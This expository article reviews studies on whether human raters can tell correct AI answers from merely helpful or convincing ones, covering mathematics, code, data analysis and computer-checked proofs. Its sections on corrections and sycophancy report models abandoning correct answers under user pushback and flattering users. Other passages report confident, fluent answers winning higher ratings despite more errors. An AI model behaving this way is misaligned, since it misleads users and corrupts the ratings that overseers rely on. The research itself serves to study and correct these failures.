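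Timothy Gowers got an answer from GPT-4 that was even closer to being right. He asked whether some positive integer n makes n + k divisible by k for every k from 1 to 100. The least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to 100 works, because every k divides it. After some leading questions, GPT-4 proposed this number minus 1, with an argument that would have been correct without the "minus 1", so a reader who deletes it has the solution. Continuing the conversation was less useful. When Gowers objected that the proposed number was odd, GPT-4 answered that no such n existed, and it initially rejected the correct number when he suggested it.

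A flawed answer can hinder more than it helps when the mistake is in the plan. Hart also asked GPT-4 to prove Hurwitz's theorem, that every irrational number has infinitely many fractions p/q within 1/(√5q²) of it. GPT-4 sensibly started with continued fractions, which produce a sequence of increasingly close approximations. It then claimed without proof that each denominator is more than √5 times the one before. This is false for the golden ratio, where the denominators are the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). None of these is more than twice the one before, and √5 is about 2.24. A student who tried to supply the missing proof would therefore be trying to prove something false.

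One volunteer described a similar experience in comments collected about a month after the study. For a problem about rational approximation, a model suggested continued fractions, but the standard estimate was too weak. The volunteer asked for a closer estimate and got one, but discovered that it was false only when reviewing the conversation. Another volunteer had already wasted a lot of time pursuing things that GPT models had made up. A third compared the task to marking homework, which is easy when everything is right or wrong but harder when valid arguments are mixed with mistakes. Answers with a good plan and bad details are therefore among the hardest to check.

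### When a correct answer fails to help

In Collins and colleagues' main example of an over-long answer, a user asked GPT-4, "How should I go about finding such polynomial?" GPT-4 gave four general steps: determine the degree, use any known roots, use any other information, and multiply out. It illustrated the steps and then asked for details of the polynomial. The advice is standard school algebra, but the user presumably wanted a polynomial with particular properties, and the reply came no closer to finding it. Collins and colleagues say that such answers can get 6 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness because they are too long. However, a two-sentence version of the same advice would have been no more helpful.

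In some of Gowers's examples, the only problem with GPT-4's answer is its length. When he asked for a graph with eight vertices, each joined to three others, GPT-4 would typically list all the vertices and edges, then list the neighbours of each vertex to show that there were three. To show that a matrix was symmetric, it sometimes wrote out both the matrix and its transpose to show that they were the same. These checks are correct, but a mathematician doesn't need them and still has to read them in case one contains a mistake.

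Gowers also objected that GPT-4 usually gave an example first and then verified it, instead of working out what an example would have to look like. He notes that mathematicians often publish constructions in the same unhelpful style. A reader can confirm that such an example works without learning how to find another.

Other correct answers don't fit the problem. A volunteer who had never heard of a B-algebra asked for the definition and got one that was probably correct but didn't help with the problem, because ProofWiki uses the term in an unusual sense. Wenda Li, the third case-study author, asked GPT-4 to prove an inequality about how far a random variable falls from its mean. GPT-4 answered that it follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which is the same inequality written with different letters. Li sees this as a good sign that GPT-4 could match the same statement in different notation,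 but a student who needed a proof would learn only what the inequality is called.

An answer can also contain the right fact without connecting it to the question. Gowers asked whether one can pair off the rational numbers with the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, keeping both sets in order. This is possible, but GPT-4 repeatedly gave false proofs that it was not. When he asked about the back-and-forth technique, GPT-4 correctly explained that it proves a theorem of Cantor's. The original question is a special case of that theorem, but GPT-4 then argued that the technique would not work there. Collins and colleagues cite this exchange as an example of a correct but unhelpful answer, though someone who already saw the connection might have found the theorem very useful.

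Sometimes a correct answer gives away too much. One volunteer asked for hints, got poor ones, and found a full step-by-step solution more helpful. But the same volunteer pointed out that a full solution takes away a student's chance to think about the problem. Volunteers in CheckMate rated how much an answer would help someone solve the problem, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean a student would learn from the answer.

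### Ratings by type of request

The CheckMate team also sorted 256 of the volunteers' queries by type and compared the ratings. Requests for definitions received some of the most helpful answers. A definition is usually short and has a standard form, so a correct one is ready to use. The models did badly when users tried to correct them, often apologising and then repeating the mistake or making another. Collins and colleagues call these exchanges "frustration cycles". Ratings generally fell as conversations went on.

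This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the request. People correct a model only after it makes or seems to make a mistake, so corrections are more common on problems that are difficult for the model. A definition requested in the middle of such a problem might also have received a lower rating than usual.

Li's case study shows how a correction can make an answer worse. GPT-4 had correctly treated (√2 − 2)², which is about 0.34, as positive. When Li asked whether it was sure, it apologised and gave the value as 0. It returned to the right answer only when he asked why it had changed its answer. Li suspects that RLHF causes this behaviour, because the training mostly treats human feedback as right.

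### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

GPT-4's errors made it hard to separate an answer's usefulness from its correctness. This became easier in 2026, when AI systems began to produce research results that proof checkers could verify. In July, the AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that a polynomial map must be invertible as a whole if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, a condition that makes the map invertible near every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample, an explicit formula in three variables, with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day the counterexample was announced.

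The mathematician Terence Tao posted an explanation the next day, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026). He calls the verification extremely quick, since a reader only has to calculate a determinant and substitute three points to see that they map to the same place. But the formula looked to him like a "massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, as many as 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, and a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

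Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, so the map can't be inverted as a whole. It can still be inverted locally because Tao requires the linear and quadratic polynomials to share no root, so after a small change to the cubic, one can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial. Finally, Tao proves by calculation that a certain three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, though he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

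Both versions are correct, but only the second explains why three points collide. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen give a more limited explanation, accounting for the formula's combinations of variables but not their coefficients. A reader could find any of the three versions helpful, depending on whether they want to confirm the result, remember it or find others like it.

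Many computer-checked proofs are too long for anyone to study in this way. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to run Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

Readers also need to know which statement the computer has checked. The post gives some Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. Lean accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. A related problem affects the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, where about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Like the B-algebra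 definition, such code can be correct and still not answer the reader's question.

Some mathematicians and computer scientists think that unreadable proofs have little value. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and argue that it uses up mathematicians' limited attention for reading proofs. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a practical reason to want to understand an answer, which is that people who lack crucial understanding often can't work out what to ask. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and make intelligibility and insight part of the definition of a proof. By that standard, an argument nobody can follow is not a proof, even if a computer has verified every step. Their definition makes a kind of helpfulness a condition of correctness,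 which is the reverse of what some rating guidelines do.

In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) replies that mathematicians have always given more credit for the first proof of a result than for a clearer later one. He may be right about careers, but a proof can earn its author credit without helping its readers.

These essays are not ratings, so they don't show how many mathematicians would find a particular proof unhelpful. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures one aspect of how proofs are written, the repetition in Lean proofs. A writer can shorten a repetitive proof by stating the repeated part once and reusing it, and the study estimates how much of the possible shortening the writer has achieved. The figure was 73% for Mathlib, Lean's main human-checked library, and 61% for other human research code. It was lower for OpenAI's proofs than for Mathlib, even when the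 comparison left out proofs that use automation. The measure covers only repetition, and a proof without any can still be obscure. The annotators in the university mathematics course described earlier did judge clarity separately, but they were rating replies to students, not research proofs.

One response is to shorten proofs automatically. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), an AI model proposes edits to a Lean proof, and Lean measures their effect on length, checking time and compatibility between versions of Lean. Improving these measures doesn't guarantee that a person will find the proof easier to follow. Rewriting proofs for readers may be more promising. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read even for experts, and reported that a colleague got a better-written version of one just by asking Claude. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*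 (2026), Tao praises four mathematicians who used AI to find a proof strategy but wrote the final argument by hand, with a readable overview.

Understanding an AI's answer still takes time. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI has made them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it can often do in minutes what would have taken them hours. They still have to choose what to prove, organise the results and understand them.

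### Is "wrong but helpful" a misjudgement?

Raters can find an answer helpful even when they notice its flaws. The volunteer gave the Rank-Nullity answer 2 for correctness, so overlooked errors don't explain why it seemed helpful. A rater who misses an error will usually score the answer high for both correctness and helpfulness, so it won't appear as "wrong but helpful". Welleck and colleagues' students had the published proof in front of them and still judged more of the best system's steps useful than correct.

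The volunteer could still have misjudged how helpful the answer was, especially if they were rating it for an imagined undergraduate. Someone who knows the proof can see at once that the Rank-Nullity Theorem belongs in it and the surrounding argument doesn't, but an undergraduate may keep the wrong part. Collins and colleagues did not test whether the answer helped undergraduates finish the proof.

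Hints that save experts time on average can lose novices time. Suppose a hint has probability p of pointing to a workable approach, which would save S minutes, and takes c minutes to read. An expert who recognises a bad approach while reading gains pS − c minutes on average. A novice who can't recognise it also loses L minutes following it, and so gains pS − (1 − p)L − c. With made-up times of S = 40, c = 5 and L = 60, and p = 1/2, the expert gains 15 minutes on average and the novice loses 15. With the same times, the expert benefits if more than 12.5% of hints are workable, while the novice needs more than 65%.

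Experts do seem to use models in this way. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who finds models useful in his research, describes giving any promising argument to two or three other models and asking them to find mistakes. He then reads the argument critically himself, because he doesn't think their agreement settles the matter. A novice could also ask other models but would struggle to read the argument critically. One CheckMate volunteer was afraid of developing "incorrect understandings" from a model that can present wrong arguments very convincingly.

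## Can raters tell whether an answer is correct?

A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. A confident, detailed and well-organised answer tends to look both correct and helpful, even if it is false. If volunteers scored correctness and helpfulness purely by how convincing each answer seemed, the two scores would correlate perfectly even if most of the convincing answers were false. The CheckMate volunteers didn't judge purely in this way. One of them pointed out that a model's supposed example of a polynomial with more roots than its degree had degree 2 and only two roots. But volunteers also gave full marks to some false answers.

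### False answers with full marks

Among volunteers who rated their confidence in solving a problem alone at 3 out of 6 ("may be able to solve on my own") or lower, Collins and colleagues found some who rated a false answer "completely correct".

One of these answers concerned the minimal polynomial of a matrix A, which is the polynomial of lowest degree, with leading coefficient 1, that gives the zero matrix when A is substituted for x. For example, substituting A into x² − 3x + 2 gives A² − 3A + 2I, where I is the identity matrix. The result is the zero matrix if A has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The volunteer had to prove that every n × n matrix has a minimal polynomial, with degree at most n².

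The model's answer started with a polynomial p for which p(A) = 0, took a non-zero polynomial q of the lowest degree among those that divide p, and gave q as the minimal polynomial. However, the lowest-degree polynomials that divide p are constants, such as 1, which gives the identity matrix instead of zero. The argument still fails if constants are excluded. In the example above, x − 1 divides x² − 3x + 2 and has a lower degree, but A − I is not zero.

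The volunteer missed a fairly subtle error. Choosing q from the polynomials that give zero for A would repair the proof, and a reader who knows the definition might supply this condition without noticing that it is missing. Collins and colleagues remark that people often make the same mistake.

Other errors were easier to find. One answer stated that a Hermitian matrix equals its transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped) and that entries on opposite sides of the diagonal are complex conjugates, meaning their imaginary parts have opposite signs. The second statement is true, but it contradicts the first unless all the entries are real, so a reader could have found the problem without a textbook. Another volunteer accepted a faulty proof about 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ, the equation from Hart's case study. The proof claims that every term of (2k + 1)ⁿ containing 2ⁱ, for i above 0, is divisible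 by 4, but when i is 1, 2ⁱ is only 2. In a fourth case, the model gave the degree of a polynomial as n when it was n + 1.

These examples show that such mistakes happened, but not how often. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, reports that less confident participants were more likely to rate incorrect answers as correct. Collins and colleagues don't establish this, because they describe individual cases without giving the rate at which more or less confident participants accepted false answers. The University of Cambridge's *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots* adds that the problem was most notable with the models optimised for chat. A fluent style may help explain both this and the volunteers' preference for those models as assistants.

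Some volunteers described how they handled answers they were unsure about. One admitted to being "often too lazy to check" long replies and tried not to rely much on outside sources. This volunteer also noted that finding a mistake in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. Another looked up facts and proofs, reasoning that a scientific study should not depend on a participant's own errors. A third suggested searching textbooks and papers, or asking the model the same question from different angles.

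Asking the model again is the riskiest of these methods, because a user who doubts a correct answer may lead the model to change it. Models can be sycophantic, giving users the answers they want at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test with medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed.

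Current undergraduates in mathematics gave the lowest average correctness score, 3.1, while professors averaged 4.5 and people with a master's degree 4.67, so less experienced volunteers were not always more trusting. Collins and colleagues suggest that students who are learning to write rigorous proofs expect every detail, while experienced mathematicians accept an outline. But each group had only two to seven entries and rated different answers, so the students may have received worse ones. A low average also doesn't show that the students gave their low scores to the incorrect answers.

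### Confident wording

Researchers can measure the influence of style by changing how a model writes and comparing ordinary raters' judgements with more careful checks. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to write in one of four styles: cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar; authoritative and persuasive; very simple; or very complex. A baseline version had no style instruction. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, producing 1,500 outputs in all.

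One group of online crowdworkers scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether it contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual ones, and a third scored how assertive and complex it was. Since the instructions could also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs, excluding refusals to answer, in which the second group and the researchers found factual errors.

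| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the style became more confident, crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and the researchers found more. Crowdworkers judged the cautious outputs the least accurate of the five styles, while the researchers judged them the most accurate. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious outputs tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. For example, when asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it knew little about sloe gin and briefly described how to make ordinary gin instead.

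The evidence that the crowdworkers were lenient is stronger than the evidence that actual errors increased. If the 300 checked outputs were divided evenly among the styles, each of the researchers' percentages comes from about 60 outputs, so 12.5% and 24.6% represent only about 8 and 15 outputs with errors. Chance could produce that difference. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased. Still, they found more factual errors than the crowdworkers did in every style, and the gap was widest for the authoritative outputs.

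Confidently worded outputs also tended to get higher preference ratings, with assertiveness and overall quality correlated at r = 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from raters liking assertive answers and how much from good answers seeming assertive. But the cautious outputs received the lowest quality scores, even though the researchers found the fewest factual errors in them. So a model that sounds confident can score higher on both scales without being more accurate, which is a problem if developers train models on such ratings.

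Complex language had a correlation of 0.53 with quality, but it made no significant difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers marked. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex outputs than in the simple ones, so a rater who preferred complex language would have slightly favoured the more accurate outputs.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that raters' overall impression of an answer can also make them see errors that aren't there. Hosking and colleagues occasionally showed crowdworkers an output that the model had written for a different request. The mismatch makes the output irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in the mismatched outputs. The researchers suspect that people first decide whether an answer is good, and that this then influences how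 they judge each kind of error.

The crowdworkers rated the misplaced output lower than its partner more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention to the task. They probably had too little time. The instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but error-checking paid 60p for two outputs. Median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, so a typical worker would have spent less than three minutes on each pair.

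### Long explanations

Length has a similar effect to confident wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The 301 participants lived in the United States and mostly lacked expertise in the questions' subjects. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from academic and professional fields, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. All three models are now old.

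In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct. In the second, the researchers varied the explanations' length and how certain they sounded, with three levels of each. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers had fixed the model's answer before asking for an explanation, so a longer explanation could not have made the answer more accurate.

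Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A participant who expected a model to do as well as it usually does would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions, however carefully they read the explanations.

For correlations, it matters more whether participants gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones. Someone who gives 95% to every correct answer and 85% to every incorrect one is far too confident but separates them perfectly, while giving 55% to everything may be right on average but doesn't separate them at all. Steyvers and colleagues also measured this ability, and found that the models' internal confidence (the probability a model assigns to its own answer) distinguished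 correct from incorrect answers better than the participants did. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about reliability that participants didn't get from the models' explanations.

The gap shrank when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that explanations sounded uncertain when the model was unsure. Participants then judged the answers more accurately without extra training or time. This suggests that relying on tone is sometimes reasonable. People who explain a point confidently and in detail often do know more about it. But a model can produce the same style when instructed to, as Hosking and colleagues showed, so the style is informative only if it is linked to the model's accuracy.

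### Programmers who could run the code

Raters with relevant skills and better tools also miss errors. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. They found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information, using a strict standard that counted an answer as incorrect if even one sentence was false.

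They then asked 12 people with programming experience, mostly students, to rate answers to up to eight of these questions. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer that the original questioner had accepted, without being told which was which. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. All of them tested code from at least one answer, but they still failed to recognise an incorrect answer 39% of the time.

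Seven participants said ChatGPT's logical, easy-to-read explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Participants were especially likely to miss errors they could find only by running a program or reading long documentation. ChatGPT's answers often contained confident phrases such as "this will certainly fix it". Human answers more often contained phrases like "I guess" and warnings about side effects.

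The ratings still followed correctness to some extent. On a five-point scale, participants rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's answers 3.21. The averages for usefulness were 4.21 and 3.42. Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time, and ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

In Kabir and colleagues' test, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer about 20 times, and 77% of the answers they chose were incorrect. ChatGPT had answered five of the test's questions incorrectly and three correctly, so about 63% of these answers would have been incorrect if participants' reasons for choosing them had nothing to do with accuracy. With so few choices, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance, but there is no sign that participants chose ChatGPT mainly when it was right. People who want a correct answer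 can still choose a wrong one because they believe it is correct.

### Answers that agree with the user

An answer can also be convincing because it repeats what the reader already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this by having people choose between two responses to a user with a common misconception: a truthful one that explained why the user was wrong and a sycophantic one that agreed. People chose the sycophantic response in what the researchers call a "non-negligible" fraction of cases.

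The researchers deliberately made the test difficult. To get a persuasive sycophantic answer, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The result shows that people sometimes choose a well-written falsehood over an explanation of the truth, even when they see both. It doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use, where nobody picks the most persuasive of thousands of answers.

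Raters favour agreement less strongly in ordinary preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers, using a grader that took account of whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Preferring agreement doesn't always mean preferring a wrong answer, because the answer that agrees with the user is correct when the user is right.

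People also have trouble noticing sycophancy in advice about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom talked to a model about a real conflict from their past. After talking to a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies higher in quality and trusted it more.

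These questions, such as whether someone should apologise to a friend, had no single correct answer, so the participants' ratings don't show that they preferred false answers to true ones. Their judgements of objectivity are more relevant. According to Stanford University (2026), participants described sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as objective at the same rate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises other studies in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, says users know that models flatter them, but that general knowledge evidently didn't help participants recognise which replies were slanted in their favour.

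### Expertise, time and reference answers

Kabir and colleagues' own checks give some idea of how many more errors careful raters can find. Labelling the 517 ChatGPT answers took them about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer, though some of that time went into labelling other qualities, such as conciseness. The participants got through about five questions in 20 minutes, with two answers to each, so they had roughly two minutes per answer. In two minutes, a rater can't read much documentation and often can't be sure that code which runs once will work in other cases.

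Practice and clear definitions also help. When the two main labellers in that study first compared their work, their Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.45. They discussed each disagreement, rewrote the definitions and tried again, eventually reaching 0.83 on new answers. The students who judged machine-written proofs for Welleck and colleagues reached only 0.24, even though they had training and a published proof to refer to. But the tasks were different, and raters may find it harder to agree on a gap in a proof than on a function that doesn't exist.

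Raters who often agree can still be inaccurate, because two raters can miss the same plausible mistake. The annotators in the university mathematics course agreed 92% of the time in 2026 on whether a model's replies were correct, but they may have agreed that some wrong replies were correct. Finding those replies would require an independent check, such as a proof checker or a specialist's review.

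The evidence that expertise helps raters spot incorrect answers is weak. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between how familiar participants were with a topic and whether they overlooked an incorrect answer, but their sample of 12 people judging about five questions each was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hosking and colleagues call their own annotations "expert", but they were checking product descriptions and household instructions, which are outside their research field. Much of their advantage over the crowdworkers probably came from taking more care.

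A reference answer gives raters something to compare with, but it can mislead them when a question has several good answers. Kabir and colleagues found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent in some way with the accepted human answer, while 52% contained an error. So at least 26% differed from the human answer without being wrong, often because they solved the problem by another method. A rater who treated every difference as a mistake would have rejected all of these. The programmers in the user study always saw the accepted answer alongside ChatGPT's, but they didn't know which was which. Four said they compared the two answers and picked the one that made more sense.

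These comparisons change several things at once, so they can't separate the effects of time, expertise and a reference answer. The figures also come mostly from models that made many mistakes, and the effect of missed errors depends on how common errors are. Suppose raters overlook 39% of incorrect answers, like Kabir and colleagues' participants, and never reject a correct one. If half of a model's answers are incorrect, 28% of the answers that raters accept will be wrong. If only 5% are incorrect, that share falls to 2%, although the raters are no better at finding errors. A stronger model's errors may also be harder to spot, in which case raters would overlook more than 39% of them.

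## Outside mathematics, do people prefer the correct answer?

Outside mathematics, people also give higher ratings to answers they believe are correct, sometimes more consistently than the mathematicians did. The link between ratings and correctness is weaker when a test or another judge, rather than the rater, determines which answers are correct. Raters miss some errors, but they also choose answers for their completeness, charts or tone, and they value flawed answers that are easy to fix.

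### Two scores for the same answer

The closest parallels to the CheckMate study are HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, NVIDIA datasets in which annotators scored each answer for both helpfulness and correctness. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.85 between the two scores across the 37,120 answers in HelpSteer. The correlation was 0.94 across the 21,362 answers in HelpSteer2. The table shows how strongly each of the other scores correlated with helpfulness.

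| Score | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited annotators in the United States for both datasets. For HelpSteer, candidates took an English test and a training course that ended with 35 sample answers to score. Each answer in the dataset was then scored by one annotator. Many requests came with a passage to summarise, rewrite or search for information, so annotators could check the answer against the passage.

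HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, and at least three rated each answer. Most requests came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Wang and colleagues left out programming requests because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. The guidelines for both datasets defined the two scores in overlapping ways, which accounts for some of the agreement between the scores.

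In HelpSteer, correctness scores alone account for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness scores. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%. Coherent answers did get higher helpfulness scores, but coherence adds almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness that already uses correctness. Either annotators cared about little except correctness, or they barely distinguished between correctness and helpfulness when scoring.

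Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose to 0.94 in HelpSteer2 because stronger models wrote nearly all the answers coherently, so helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. But correctness scores also varied more in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27, up from 0.99. By the earlier formula for a change in spread, this alone would raise a correlation of 0.85 to about 0.90.

Combining several annotators' scores probably explains much of the remaining increase, because it cancels out some individual quirks. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three annotations per answer that agreed most closely, and removed answers whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. The final dataset contains only about half of all annotations. The 0.94 correlation therefore applies to answers that people rated similarly, and it would probably be lower for a single untrained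 rater.

The same annotators also chose between pairs of answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of their preference and the difference between the two helpfulness scores. This sets a limit on how weakly preference could follow correctness. If two quantities have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other is at least

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

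If differences in correctness correlate with differences in helpfulness as strongly as the scores do (0.94), then the correlation between preference and the difference in correctness must be at least 0.71. However, annotators scored both answers just before choosing, and few people would choose an answer they had just marked as less helpful. The choices did add some information, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

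### Code that fails its tests

In programming, researchers can compare ratings with checked correctness because they can run the code. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 programmers at a large technology company to judge short Python functions written by five models. For each task, the programmers saw a model's function and a correct one, without knowing which was which, and rated how equivalent the two were. They then learned which function came from the model and rated how useful it would be as a starting point. The researchers also ran unit tests on each function, checking its output for sample inputs against the expected output.

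Usefulness correlated at 0.87 with the programmers' own judgement of accuracy, but at only 0.62 with passing the tests. This gap could appear even if every rating were accurate, because a pass-or-fail result treats a near miss and complete nonsense alike, which lowers the correlation. Suppose accuracy follows a bell curve and the best 27% of functions pass the tests, the share that passed here. Replacing each function's accuracy with a pass or fail would then reduce a correlation of 0.87 to about 0.65.

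Programmers often found incorrect code useful. They rated 42% of the functions that failed the tests as at least "somewhat useful", compared with 97% of those that passed. One function for counting even and odd numbers failed its tests, but programmers only needed to add an absolute value to fix it. Usefulness ratings tracked the estimated effort of repairing the code (a correlation of 0.94) even more closely than they tracked perceived accuracy.

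The 42% is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of failed code. Dibia and colleagues chose a third of the problems because the largest model's code had failed the tests despite closely resembling the correct solution. Programmers could also see the correct solution when they estimated how easily they could repair the model's version, and someone without it might need much longer to find the fault.

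People who rate code's usefulness before trying to use it are predicting how useful it will be. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared preferences with results. In the study, 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could, and hidden tests checked whether each task was complete. Some programmers worked alone, while others had a model that suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The table covers the three models tested in both forms.

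| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness, out of 10 | Average time per task, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | 10 seconds more |

Programmers liked CodeLlama-34b least, but they worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. More than half of those who commented on its autocomplete suggestions complained that it lacked context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. In the chat window, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models. These problems may have lowered its ratings without slowing programmers much overall.

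Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences do not correlate with performance, but their conclusion depends on a single model. Programmers accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions most often and saved the most time with it. GPT-3.5 was the only model that saved them a statistically significant amount of time, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks they completed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people preferred an assistant that helped them solve fewer problems.

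Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b were more likely to remain unchanged over the next minute than those from CodeLlama-7b. This ranking of the models matches the time savings better than the ranking by acceptance rate does. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to read it more easily and then delete it, so what they keep may be a better measure of preference than what they first accept.

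### Complete data analyses

Tests can show whether a short function works, but a full data analysis may have many acceptable forms. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users upload data and a question to the DSArena website. Two models each analyse the data and write a report, and the user picks the better report before learning the models' names. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

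Users gave reasons for 1,751 of these votes by ticking one or more boxes. They ticked "more complete" in 60.9% of them, "more accurate" in 48.5% and "better charts" in 31.8%. Accuracy may also have mattered to users who didn't tick "more accurate", because a user who thought both reports were accurate would have had no reason to tick it. The ticks record users' impressions, so a winning report marked "more accurate" may not have been more accurate.

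After controlling for which models were competing and for the other features they measured, Sun and colleagues found that reports with more figures or tables than their competitor were more likely to win votes. A lead of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, which would raise an even chance to 63%. The same lead in tables multiplied the odds by 1.58, which would raise an even chance to 61%. The number of words had no clear effect. A preference for figures isn't necessarily superficial, since a good figure can make a result easier to understand, but the number of figures doesn't show whether they are accurate.

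Sun and colleagues gave 500 of the comparisons to three AI judges to see what happens when appearance and correctness conflict. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these (40.5%), while each judge chose it in 25 to 29 (67.6% to 78.4%).

In one comparison, a user asked for a survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for an event to happen. The user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking, while all three judges preferred the one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two judges favoured the GPT report's handling of "censored" cases, which are people whose records stop before the event. They also noted that it didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference. The Claude report had better charts.

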